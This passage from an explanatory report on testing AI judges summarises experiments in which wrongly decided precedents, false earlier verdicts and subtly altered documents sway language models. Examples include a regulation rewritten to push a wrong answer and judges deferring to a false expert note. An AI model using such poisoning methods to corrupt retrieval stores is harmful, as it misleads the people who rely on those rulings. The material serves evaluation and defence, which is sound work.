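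The middle row shows how much of this comes from the facts. Approvable cases with no recorded decision lowered approval from 55.1% to 33.1%, which accounts for 22.0 points of the 49.5-point fall with wrong denials. Adding "deny" accounts for the other 27.5. With wrong approvals, the facts account for 4.1 points and the decisions for 14.4.

Comparing wrong decisions with correct ones on the same facts removes most of the imbalance. Switching the decisions changed approval by 38.5 points beside approvable cases and by 44.9 points beside deniable ones, which average to the label effect of 41.7 points. The 6.4-point difference between them has an interval from −26.9 to 39.9, so there is no good evidence that one kind of error had more influence than the other.

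The table suggests that "deny" had more influence than "approve", whether or not the recorded decision was correct. Compared with the same cases without decisions, recorded denials moved the approval rate by 27.5 and 30.5 points, while recorded approvals moved it by only 11.0 and 14.4. These figures come from a single model and have no uncertainty intervals, so the pattern needs confirming.

Testing with correct precedents alone would also mislead. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests when shown correctly approved cases, 11 points less than without precedents. When shown the same cases without their decisions, it approved 33.1%. The facts of the cases therefore lowered approval by about 22 points, and the decisions raised it by 11. An evaluator who saw only the first comparison might conclude that DeepSeek ignored the past decisions or even reacted against them.

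When all the stored decisions are correct, the facts and decisions push the ruling in opposite directions, which hides much of the judge's reliance on the decisions. Approval differed by only 15.4 points between correctly approved and correctly denied precedents. The gap between wrongly approved and wrongly denied precedents was 68.0 points, because facts and decisions push the ruling in the same direction when the decisions are wrong. A company that observed its AI judge only with correct past cases could therefore badly underestimate how much wrong records would affect the judge's rulings.

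### Less similar precedents and clearer cases

The large label effects depended on precedents that were nearly copies of the target request. When these were replaced with close variants of another request under the same policy, DeepSeek's label effect fell from 42.7 points (31.5 to 53.4) to 9.0 points (0.0 to 16.5). The facts contrast was −22.3 points (−34.8 to −9.3) with the borrowed precedents, not detectably different from the −29.0 points with the target's own. The borrowed cases also relied partly on other rules, so lower similarity may not be the only reason the label effect fell.

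On the fictional policies, other clear cases under the same policy had a larger label effect, between 15.4 and 22.8 points, so the influence of less similar precedents seems to vary with the material. A real claims team may rarely have three near-copies of a new request on file. If so, the figures for less similar precedents are a better guide to its risk than the 42.7 points.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the label effect depended on the requests being close calls by adding 72 requests from outside their borderline selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. These requests had no close variants of their own, so all targets received borrowed precedents. The label effect was 11.5 points (2.2 to 20.9) on the borderline requests and 4.0 points (0.3 to 7.8) on the others. The 4.0-point effect narrowly missed the researchers' criterion for success, with a p-value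 of 0.0504 against a limit of 0.05.

For this experiment, they also grouped all 137 requests by how DeepSeek ruled on them without precedents. The label effect was −0.3 points (−3.6 to 2.7) on the 44 requests it always denied, 9.8 points (−0.5 to 22.1) on the 51 it always approved, and 13.1 points (3.9 to 21.9) on the 42 where its rulings varied. Borrowed precedents therefore seem to have little effect on requests DeepSeek always denies, but may have more on those it always approves. It is still unclear whether a wrong ruling on a near-copy would change the decision in a clear case.

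### Cases with a computed answer

The experiment closest to a true planted-error test used 24 requests under five of the fictional policies. These were the cases that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. No discretionary rule applied, and no request was close to its limit. Computer code determined the correct answers, which were half approvals and half denials.

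The code also generated three precedents for each request, with the same policy, kind of calculation and right answer as the request. When the researchers reversed the recorded decisions, all three precedents supported a ruling that was certainly wrong for the request too. In the experiments on borderline requests, however, a precedent and the request may call for different rulings, so a judge who approves the request after seeing three wrong approvals may still be right. Those experiments measure how much the recorded decisions sway a judge, not how often the judge repeats an error.

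DeepSeek decided each of the 24 requests six times in each condition, making 144 rulings per condition. It made 29 wrong rulings without precedents (79.9% accuracy), 9 when the precedents had correct decisions (93.8%) and 27 when those decisions were reversed (81.2%).

The result is inconclusive. The 12.5-point difference between correct and reversed decisions has an interval from −1.5 to 31.9, which is compatible with both no effect and one as large as Luna's average effect on the fictional policies. The p-value of 0.063 was also above the researchers' limit. Compared with having no precedents, planted errors left accuracy almost unchanged, with an interval of about 14 points either way. For a refund desk, this would mean that wrong precedents removed the benefit of having precedents without making DeepSeek worse than it was alone, though the interval is wide enough that substantial harm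 remains possible.

The test was also narrow. It used only DeepSeek, with thinking off, which got a fifth of these simple calculations wrong on its own. A judge who does the arithmetic reliably might rely less on past decisions. More cases, policies and judges are needed to find out whether AI judges repeat a planted error when the rules give a definite answer. So far the evidence for copying is much stronger on close calls.

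### Earlier verdicts and scores

Other experiments in 2026 gave AI judges an earlier verdict on the same item they were judging. This tests for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a value seen beforehand. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used messaging campaigns that people had already classified as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 campaigns, the researchers picked one of the two wrong classes at random and gave it to GPT-4.1 as the result of an earlier evaluation.

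GPT-4.1 chose the planted class for 11.4% of the campaigns without the earlier result and for 18.7% with it. If the increase is due to copying, the formula gives a copying probability of about 8%. Of the 167 campaigns GPT-4.1 had classified correctly on its own, 17 (about 10%) changed to the planted class. The effect is far smaller than the label effects on borderline requests, but the experiments differ. Here GPT-4.1 saw one earlier result instead of three, and the researchers hadn't selected the campaigns for difficulty. The prompt also described the item as a revision and gave the attempt number, so the wrong class may not explain the whole change.

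Seeing wrong labels also made GPT-4.1 less likely to correct existing mistakes. On 222 other campaigns that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 found the right class 21.6% of the time without seeing the old classifier's answer and 11.3% of the time when it saw it. Calling the item a revision without showing the old answer gave a rate of 23.0%, which suggests that the revision wording did not cause the drop.

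Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier results helped in this task. With the warning, it classified 163 campaigns correctly when shown no earlier result, and it changed only 7 of those to the planted class when a wrong result was added. Overall accuracy stayed at 74.4%. Asking for step-by-step analysis had no clear benefit. Neither instruction reduced the effect of an earlier result when GPT-4.1 scored a written summary from 0 to 5.

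Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight models score 20 texts on that scale, with and without a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. Seven models gave lower average scores when the earlier score was included. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B.

An earlier verdict can sway AI judges even when they are able to check the facts themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, let AI judges run code, query databases and inspect files to find out whether another AI system had completed its task. Adding a false note that an expert had reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. Another model compared the judges' work with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, it classified 67% to 75% of the harmful changes as cases where the judge investigated,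 reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

Earlier verdicts on different items are closer to precedents. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or a comment was appropriate. The models answered either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or balanced. The model's most frequent answer changed after earlier verdicts in 15.3% of comparisons, though some of these changes would have happened by chance. As in the refund experiments, answers shifted most in doubtful cases, by an average of 13.5 points on the items a model was least certain about and 4.1 points on those where it had always given the same answer. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five.

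The direction of this shift is uncertain. Temkit describes it as a general drift towards "no", but under the paper's definition of the bias score, the reported figures mean fewer "no" answers after a mostly negative history. In a separate measurement on two models, "yes" became more likely after both positive and negative histories. The experiment shows that a series of past rulings can affect how a model judges an unrelated item. It didn't test whether wrong rulings spread, because the earlier verdicts in these conversations were all correct.

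## How the effect grows with the number of wrong rulings

In their main comparisons, Yao and colleagues gave all three precedents the same recorded decision, so the judge saw either three planted errors or none. With a store that contains only a few mistakes, a judge will more often see one wrong ruling beside two correct ones. To test these intermediate cases, an evaluator varies the *dose*, the amount of planted error, and measures the match rate at each level. The result is called a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology.

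### Three ways to measure the dose

An experiment can vary the share of stored rulings that are wrong, the number of wrong rulings the judge sees, or how closely the wrong rulings resemble the new case. A company that audits its records learns only the first of these. The judge sees only the rulings that the search retrieves, so its decisions depend on how many of those are wrong and how closely the wrong ones resemble the new case.

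If a share p of the stored rulings is wrong at random and the search returns three cases, the chance that all three are correct is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one is wrong is 3p(1 − p)², that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and that all three are wrong is p³.

| Share of the store that is wrong | No errors shown | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
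| 25% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 14.1% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

When a quarter of the stored rulings are wrong, 58% of targets get at least one wrong ruling, but 16% get mostly wrong ones. If the search returns fifteen cases, as in case law grounding, nearly 99% of targets get at least one wrong ruling and fewer than 2% get mostly wrong ones. Retrieving more cases therefore protects a judge who follows the majority, but it exposes almost every target to some error.

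Real errors are unlikely to be random. A clerk who misreads a rule will get a group of similar cases wrong, and the search tends to retrieve similar cases together. In the extreme case, a quarter of the targets get three wrong rulings and the rest get none. The average is still 0.75 wrong rulings per target, but the share of targets with mostly wrong rulings rises from 16% to 25%.

The retrieval rule also affects how many wrong labels the judge sees. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system at Meta that keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate lists and always retrieves the two nearest from each. If such a system had 900 safe and 100 unsafe cases, and the labels of a random 10% of each were reversed, the unsafe list would contain 90 correct cases and 90 wrong ones, while only about 1% of the safe list would be wrong. Since the judge sees two cases from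 each list, about a quarter of the labels it sees would be wrong, assuming wrong cases are as likely to be retrieved as correct ones. Class-RAG's main library avoids this problem because it was almost evenly split between safe and unsafe examples.

Similarity is harder to quantify. Yao and colleagues' main comparison had only two levels, near-copies and cases borrowed from another request. An evaluator could instead record each planted error's search score, or how many of its details differ from the target.

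### Reversed labels in prompts

Most experiments that varied the share of wrong labels tested in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. The tasks were mostly simple, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The examples were usually drawn at random from a dataset, and there was no written policy to contradict a wrong label. The results therefore apply only loosely to judges who are given rules and similar past cases.

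Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels hardly mattered. They tested six language models, each with two methods of getting an answer, and gave them 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. They also varied the share of correct labels from 100% down to zero. Examples with only wrong labels still gave 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct ones in three of the four combinations of model and task type. The exception was GPT-J, which lost nearly 10% when it classified texts. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

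Later that year, Yoo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages had hidden large differences between tasks. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels on 17 datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that became wrong, so mislabelling a quarter of the examples would lower accuracy by about 8 points. For single datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the highest value being for a hate speech dataset. The slope was lowest on tasks that the model could barely do even with correct labels, where there was little accuracy to lose.

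The effect also depends on the size of the model. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed. A model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would have fallen to about 10%. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as written instructions, made models less likely to follow reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with all labels reversed, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

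Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, varied the number of examples instead, from none to 40. The gap in GPT-J's accuracy between prompts with only correct labels and prompts with only wrong ones tended to widen as they added examples. With 40 examples, accuracy was 28 points lower when all labels were wrong and 12 points lower when half were. To check whether the model was copying or merely confused, they looked at tasks with more than two labels, where a confused model would spread its mistakes over all the wrong labels. GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples had used for that kind of text, about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start. They traced part of this to a few attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to later text. Switching off five heads, about 1% of the model's total, shrank the gap by 38.9%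 on average.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies varied different things. Min and colleagues changed the share of examples that were wrong, keeping the total at 16 in their main tests, while Halawi and colleagues used only wrong examples and changed how many there were. GPT-J was also the model that lost the most in Min and colleagues' own test.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave four reasons why the 2022 study could have missed an effect. It always used 16 examples, but the harm from random labels grows as examples are added. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more. On some tasks, the models may have been close to guessing. It also counted only right and wrong answers, although a model's probability for the right answer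 can fall a long way before its answer changes. An evaluator who can't see a judge's probabilities can estimate them by repeating each decision several times, which makes the effect of a few wrong rulings easier to detect.

Kossen and colleagues also disputed Wei and colleagues' claim that large models can override what they learned in training. With reversed labels, the models they tested learned to give the reversed answers more often than chance, but remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding more examples eventually stopped helping. Labels near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones, so an evaluator who always puts the planted error last could overestimate its effect.

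Newer experiments mostly confirm that the share of wrong labels matters, even for small models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested models of about a billion parameters with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% correct labels, on datasets from Min and colleagues' study. Performance varied considerably with the share of correct labels, contrary to the earlier finding. Adding examples helped only when most labels were correct, and hurt when a quarter or fewer were. In most conditions, performance changed little after eight examples.

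Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on sentiment tasks fell steeply as more examples had reversed labels. One such example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40, from above 90% to just under 50%. But on a task of spotting duplicate questions, the model was right 40.6% of the time without examples, 71.6% with eight wrongly labelled ones, and 78.4% with correctly labelled ones. As in the arithmetic cases of Yao and colleagues, the harm from wrong labels depends heavily on whether they are compared with no examples or with correct ones.

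Some reversals may appear only after many examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. A test with only a few examples could have shown no effect.

### A store with up to half of its decisions reversed

Yao and colleagues varied the share of wrong decisions in a store of past cases, which is closer to what a refund desk would face. DeepSeek ruled on the 34 borderline requests under the fictional policies, and with each request it received the three past cases that a keyword search ranked highest. Of the 102 cases retrieved, 96 were close variants of the request they were retrieved for, so the similarity between cases and requests was near its maximum throughout.

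The researchers reversed 10%, 25% or 50% of the stored decisions at random. In two further conditions, they reversed the 10% or 25% of decisions that the search ranked highest. They compared each ruling with DeepSeek's ruling on the same request when all the stored decisions were correct. A change toward the reversed decisions counted as positive, and a change in the other direction counted as negative. For example, when the errors added approvals, a change from "deny" to "approve" was positive. The table gives the average deviation in percentage points.

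| What DeepSeek saw | 10% random | 25% random | 50% random | 10% top-ranked | 25% top-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions as stored | 8.5 | 18.3 | 30.1 | 53.3 | 40.2 |
| Decisions as stored, with an instruction to work out each one again | 5.9 | 10.8 | 25.5 | 43.1 | 39.2 |
| Facts only | 3.9 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 16.7 |
| Decisions replaced by a model's own (four versions) | −1.0 to 3.9 | −2.0 to 5.9 | 3.9 to 9.8 | 7.8 to 10.8 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
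| No precedents | 3.9 | 7.8 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 18.6 |

When 25% of the records in the store were wrong, random errors moved the rulings by 18.3 points (8.1 to 32.4) and top-ranked errors moved them by 40.2 points (30.3 to 50.7). Top-ranked errors in 10% of the store had a larger estimated effect than random errors in half of it. An auditor therefore can't judge the risk well from the share of wrong records without also knowing how often the search retrieves them.

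The deviation was smaller with 25% top-ranked errors than with 10% because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a request gets two denials and one approval, and the approval and one of the denials are reversed. Two of the three decisions are now wrong, but the judge still sees two denials and one approval, so the measure counts the request as zero. The reversed decisions pointed in one direction for 91.2% of the combinations of request and run with 10% top-ranked errors, but for only 61.8% with 25%. Dividing the deviations by these shares gives about 58 points at 10% and 65 at 25%, so the errors that did not cancel had no less effect at 25%. Evaluators should record the direction of the planted errors as well as their number, or plant errors in one direction only.

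In the last row of the table, the rulings of the judge without precedents deviated by 7.8 points in the column for 25% random errors, even though this judge had no wrong decisions to follow. This is probably because the baseline judge sees correct decisions, which pull its rulings one way. Without them, the rulings drift back in the direction that the reversed decisions happen to point. The 18.3 points therefore combine the influence of wrong decisions with the loss of correct ones.

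Random errors did no visible damage on clearer cases. Yao and colleagues also tested 44 requests that a rule settled directly or after one step of arithmetic. With random errors in a quarter of the stored rulings, DeepSeek ruled correctly on 94.7% of these requests, compared with 89.4% without precedents.

### Re-deciding the retrieved cases

Yao and colleagues tried to remove the wrong decisions before they reached DeepSeek. In a separate call, a language model acting as verifier received the facts of each retrieved case without the recorded decision and ruled on it afresh. Its ruling replaced the stored one. In full verification, every case got its own call. In selective verification, the verifier first ruled on all three cases together and rated its confidence in each ruling. Only cases with low confidence or a particularly high search score then got a separate call. The verifier was either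 DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5, so there were four versions of the method.

Verification removed most of the deviation, by point estimate. The deviation fell from 18.3 points to between −2.0 and 5.9 with 25% random errors, and the interval for the reduction excluded zero in three of the four versions. With 25% top-ranked errors, it fell from 40.2 points to between 4.9 and 9.8, and all four intervals excluded zero.

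But verification failed a different test, which the researchers had set in advance. It used the shown-label shift, a measure that follows the direction of the errors in the decisions shown to DeepSeek, including any the verifier makes. If the verifier wrongly changes a denial to an approval and DeepSeek then approves the target as well, that counts as a shift even if the stored decision was correct. With 25% random errors, the shift was 15.7 points with the stored decisions and 7.8 to 10.8 points with verification. Verification therefore cut the shift by 31% to 50%, when the goal was at least 70%, and all four intervals included zero. The more favourable deviation figures come from an analysis that the researchers added to their plan.

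The deviation shows how much of the damage from wrong records verification removes. The shown-label shift also counts the verifier's new mistakes, which it makes even when every record is correct. On a fully correct store, rulings with verification differed from a ruling based on the stored decisions in 21.6% to 30.4% of cases, compared with 14.7% when the decision was simply repeated. The excess was statistically clear for only one of the four versions. A company with very few wrong records could thus do more harm than good by re-deciding all its records.

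The experiment may also overstate how well DeepSeek works as a verifier. The "correct" decisions on 288 of the 468 stored cases were DeepSeek's own, so it would usually reproduce them. It would probably do worse on cases that people had decided.

Remedies that took less work than verification were less reliable. Telling DeepSeek to work out each past decision again lowered the deviation from 18.3 to 10.8 points with 25% random errors, but made almost no difference with top-ranked errors. Taking the majority of four rulings on each target didn't help. The deviation was 17.6 points with random errors and 43.1 with top-ranked ones, because repetition averages out chance variation but not a consistent bias. Leaving out the recorded decisions worked about as well as verification against random errors and less well against top-ranked ones. It also loses any benefit from the correct decisions.

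### Choosing the doses

Every test needs a true zero dose, which is easy to get wrong. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured how often a small language model answered factual questions wrongly after he altered some of the three passages it relied on. In an earlier version of the study, the program always altered at least one passage, so even the published "clean" baseline included an altered passage. The new version checks that the prompt is identical to the unaltered one when the dose is zero.

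The actual dose can also differ from the intended one. Some of Fasolino's passages had no number or name to alter, and when he asked the program to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6% of attempts. The dose to report is the one in the prompt, as it is when the search doesn't retrieve the reversed decisions.

In the zero-dose baseline, the judge sees the same precedents, all with correct decisions. A second baseline with no precedents shows whether the judge would do better without them. *RAGStress* (2026), which tests models that answer questions from retrieved documents, uses both kinds of baseline and three levels of corruption. Its prompt doesn't tell the models to look for inconsistencies, so the results reflect how they behave without a warning.

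With three precedents, an evaluator can test every number of errors from zero to three. The evaluator should test each target case with all four error counts, because otherwise a difference between counts may only reflect a difference between cases. The evaluator should also vary which precedent is wrong and where it appears in the prompt. In Yao and colleagues' store experiment, precedents always appeared in order of search rank, so an error's rank also determined its position.

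When few rulings are wrong, planting errors directly among the precedents shown to the judge is more efficient than planting them in the store. If a random 1% of the store is wrong, about 3 targets in 100 receive any error, and the other 97 provide no evidence about copying. To predict the match rate for errors in the store, an evaluator can measure the rate with one, two and three errors planted directly, then weight each result by how often the search would return that many. A separate run with errors in the store can check the prediction.

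### A straight line or a threshold

The shape of the curve determines whether a few errors are harmless. The table shows three imaginary judges, each wrong 5% of the time without precedents. Each judge sees three precedents that call for the same ruling as the target, and the store's errors are random. The first judge copies a randomly picked precedent 60% of the time. The second copies the majority ruling 60% of the time. The third treats each past ruling as independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples with Bayes' rule.

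| Share of wrong rulings by the judge | No errors shown | One | Two | Three | 10% of store wrong | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one precedent | 2% | 22% | 42% | 62% | 8% | 17% | 32% |
| Copies the majority | 2% | 2% | 62% | 62% | 4% | 11% | 32% |
| Weighs the evidence | 0.1% | 1% | 17% | 77% | 1% | 4% | 17% |

The effect grows in a straight line for the first judge, jumps at two errors for the second, and follows a steep curve for the third, although each wrong ruling changes the third judge's odds by the same factor. A single wrong ruling barely affects this careful third judge, but three make it look worse than either of the copying judges. Tests with one and two errors are informative, whereas testing only zero and three would miss this pattern and fail to separate the two copying judges. A test with half of the store wrong would also fail to separate them.

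If the effect is linear, the match rate should rise by the same amount with each added wrong ruling, from zero to three. The evaluator can test this by comparing the three increases. A good overall fit to a straight line isn't enough to show that the effect is linear, because a line can closely fit a mild curve when there are only four points.

In existing data, the first error seems to do the most damage. Among questions that Fasolino's model had answered correctly with clean passages, it failed on 0.4% with no altered passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. But the figures for higher numbers of altered passages include only questions whose passages had enough to alter, and many of the failures were refusals to answer. The model repeated a planted detail in only 10.8% of its answers with one altered passage, 23.5% with two and 15.2% with three. This is a reason to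 count how often judges repeat the planted ruling rather than count all their errors.

Yao and colleagues' random doses show a similar pattern. The deviations of 8.5, 18.3 and 30.1 points are roughly proportional to the share of targets expected to get at least one wrong ruling (27%, 58% and 88%). However, the interval at 25% is wide enough that a straight line also fits, and opposite errors cancel more often at high doses, which by itself flattens the curve.

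An average can also hide thresholds. Suppose one wrong ruling is enough to change the outcome in a third of the cases, two are needed in another third, and three in the rest. The average match rate then rises in a straight line, even though every case has a threshold. To detect the thresholds, the evaluator has to run each case several times with each number of wrong rulings and examine the results for each case separately.

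## How believable the planted errors should be

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 14 days of purchase, or within 60 days if the item arrived damaged, and an evaluator wants to plant a wrong approval among the shop's past cases. If the customer in the old case returned an undamaged lamp after three years, almost anyone will notice the mistake, and a judge who doesn't repeat it has only shown that they were paying attention. If the lamp arrived with a small scratch and was returned after 20 days, many judges would follow the approval, but a scratch may count as damage, in which case the approval was correct.

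The most useful errors to plant are believable because they are easy to make, but clearly wrong once somebody checks. If a customer returned an undamaged lamp 12 days after delivery but 17 days after purchase, a clerk in a hurry could easily count from delivery instead of purchase and approve the return. Anyone who rereads the rule will agree that the return was too late.

### Types of wrong ruling

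A *bare reversal* switches the recorded decision and changes nothing else. Yao and colleagues planted only bare reversals, because their precedents gave the facts and a decision but no reasons. How believable such an error is depends entirely on the facts of the case.

A *misapplied exception* gives the wrong decision an apparent basis in the rules. For example, the shop might have approved the late return of an undamaged lamp under the damaged-goods rule because the box was dented. To reject this precedent, the judge has to check whether the facts fit the cited rule, which is harder than noticing that a decision has no basis.

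A past ruling can also reach the right decision for a *wrong reason*. Suppose the shop correctly refused a return after 30 days, but the recorded reason is that the customer had no receipt, and the rules don't require one. The evaluator then needs a target where the rules and this reason lead to different rulings, such as a customer without a receipt who returns a lamp after five days. A judge who refuses that return has probably copied the wrong reason from the past ruling.

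An *overruled* precedent was right when the shop decided it but would be wrong now, such as an approval after 25 days under an old 30-day limit. A judge who sees the new rules and an undated precedent can't tell it from a bare reversal. If the prompt dates both the ruling and the rule change, the test shows whether the judge notices that the precedent is out of date.

### Obvious and subtle errors in factual questions

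Most evidence on believability comes from experiments in which a passage contradicts something a language model learned in training. Early studies reported that models tended to keep their own answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) later found that models often changed their answer when the contradicting evidence was coherent and convincing.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in steps, with numbers in three of the six subjects ranging from a tenth to ten times the true value, and names ranging from slightly wrong to comical. GPT-4o accepted a document that changed a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, another city in Crimea, but rejected one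 that changed it to "Simpsonsopolis".

The models adopted the altered answer less often the further it was from the truth, and more often when they had been less sure of their own answer. Averaged over all sizes of error, GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the document 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time.

The answer key can itself be wrong. For one of the sports questions, it gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. GPT-4o gave this time even without a document, and it accepted an altered time of just over eight minutes, which is less implausible than the answer marked correct. Language models had generated the questions and checked some of them. Evaluators who plant wrong rulings need a more reliable way to check their answer keys.

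More recent experiments confirm that believable errors are more misleading. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first established what each of six models consistently believed, then showed it passages that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For a model that believed asteroid impact debris had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. In one task, the models had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

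However, the plausible contradictions in this experiment were not clearly errors. Sun and colleagues took them from datasets where questions have two or more acceptable answers, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's original belief. A model that switched had disobeyed the instruction to ignore the passage, but its new answer may have been as good as the old one. The 33.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.2 would adopt a believable answer that is definitely wrong. A planted-error test would have the same weakness if its most believable rulings were open to dispute.

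The way an error is presented also matters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a short false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (roughly 90 words) that elaborated the same claim. The passage made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, raising its probability by a median of 19 percentage points. Because the passages were both longer and more persuasive, this comparison alone can't separate the two effects. It still gives reason to expect that a wrong ruling with a paragraph of explanation will mislead judges more than a bare "approve".

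### When absurd errors work

Models don't always resist absurd claims. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about medical treatments, each paired with the clinical trials needed to answer it. In both the questions and the trials, they replaced the treatment with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged from the trials whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, with "uncertain" also allowed as an answer.

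Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatment, even when the altered treatment was an object or a poison. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped little. With it, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Some models noticed the problem but explained it away. One reasoned that the "SIM card" in a trial might be some kind of flat, absorbable material.

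The results may differ from those of the earlier experiments because the models were asked a different question. Mo and colleagues asked what the outcome was "given these studies", so a model that reported what the trials found had answered the question. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage, it resisted most of the absurd passages. An AI judge told to apply written rules should be closer to GPT-5.2's position. But if it is also told to be consistent with past decisions, it may treat the precedents as Mo and colleagues' models treated the trials.

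AI judges also resist material they have been told to follow. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), AI judges graded answers against a reference answer, which the researchers had sometimes swapped for a wrong one. The judges often failed to follow the swapped reference when it conflicted with their own knowledge. That was a failure in this task, but an evaluator who plants wrong rulings hopes judges will ignore them. By the paper's own account, the swapped references could look implausible. A judge might have followed more believable ones, so a low match rate for odd-looking errors is weak evidence of independence.

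An absurd planted ruling is therefore worth including, mostly because a judge that repeats it has a serious problem with how it uses precedents. But if the judge ignores the ruling, the evaluator learns very little about how it would handle subtler errors.

### Texts altered to mislead

Molfetta and colleagues altered documents much more subtly. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrite the supporting documents for each multiple-choice question to point towards a wrong answer without stating it. In legal texts, the model could change dates, a rule's scope or exceptions, or which of two rules takes priority, or add distracting information. In medical texts, it could change symptoms and test results, patient details that affect the choice of treatment, or the description of how a disease works, or add misleading medical history.

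One legal question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new European regulation had replaced the old quotas for saithe only, and herring remained under a different regulation. The altered version added the word "uniform" to the title, a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages completed after its publication, and a statement that it replaced all temporary arrangements. It also moved the herring provisions elsewhere. A reader could then easily conclude that the new regulation covered both fish, which was one of the wrong options.

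The table shows the percentage of correct answers with genuine and altered documents. The medical questions came from MedQA, a collection of exam questions. The legal questions had four options each. In both subjects, the prompts warned the models that the documents might be unreliable.

| Model | Law, genuine | Law, altered | Medicine, genuine | Medicine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 79.8 | 17.7 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
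| Qwen-3 8B | 86.1 | 20.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 31.8 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 87.3 | 19.5 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.4 | 13.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.5 | 13.4 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5 | 14.0 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Six of the seven models scored below 25% on the altered legal questions, which is the score expected from guessing. The documents must therefore have led them to particular wrong answers, because a model that was only confused would still guess right a quarter of the time.

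Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more easily misled. The first conclusion depends on how vulnerability is measured. When altered documents replaced genuine ones, accuracy fell more in law than in medicine for six of the seven models, but four of the seven ended up with fewer correct answers in medicine than in law. Much of the apparent difference between the two fields comes from the two GPT-OSS models, which still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly.

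The evidence on size is also weak. Molfetta and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS 120B answered fewer legal questions correctly than the much smaller Qwen-3 8B when the documents were altered. But these models differ in more than size. Within the Qwen family, the larger model did slightly better with altered documents, and the two GPT-OSS models did almost equally well in law, though one is six times the size of the other. Larger models lost more accuracy in law, but partly because they had done so well with the genuine documents.

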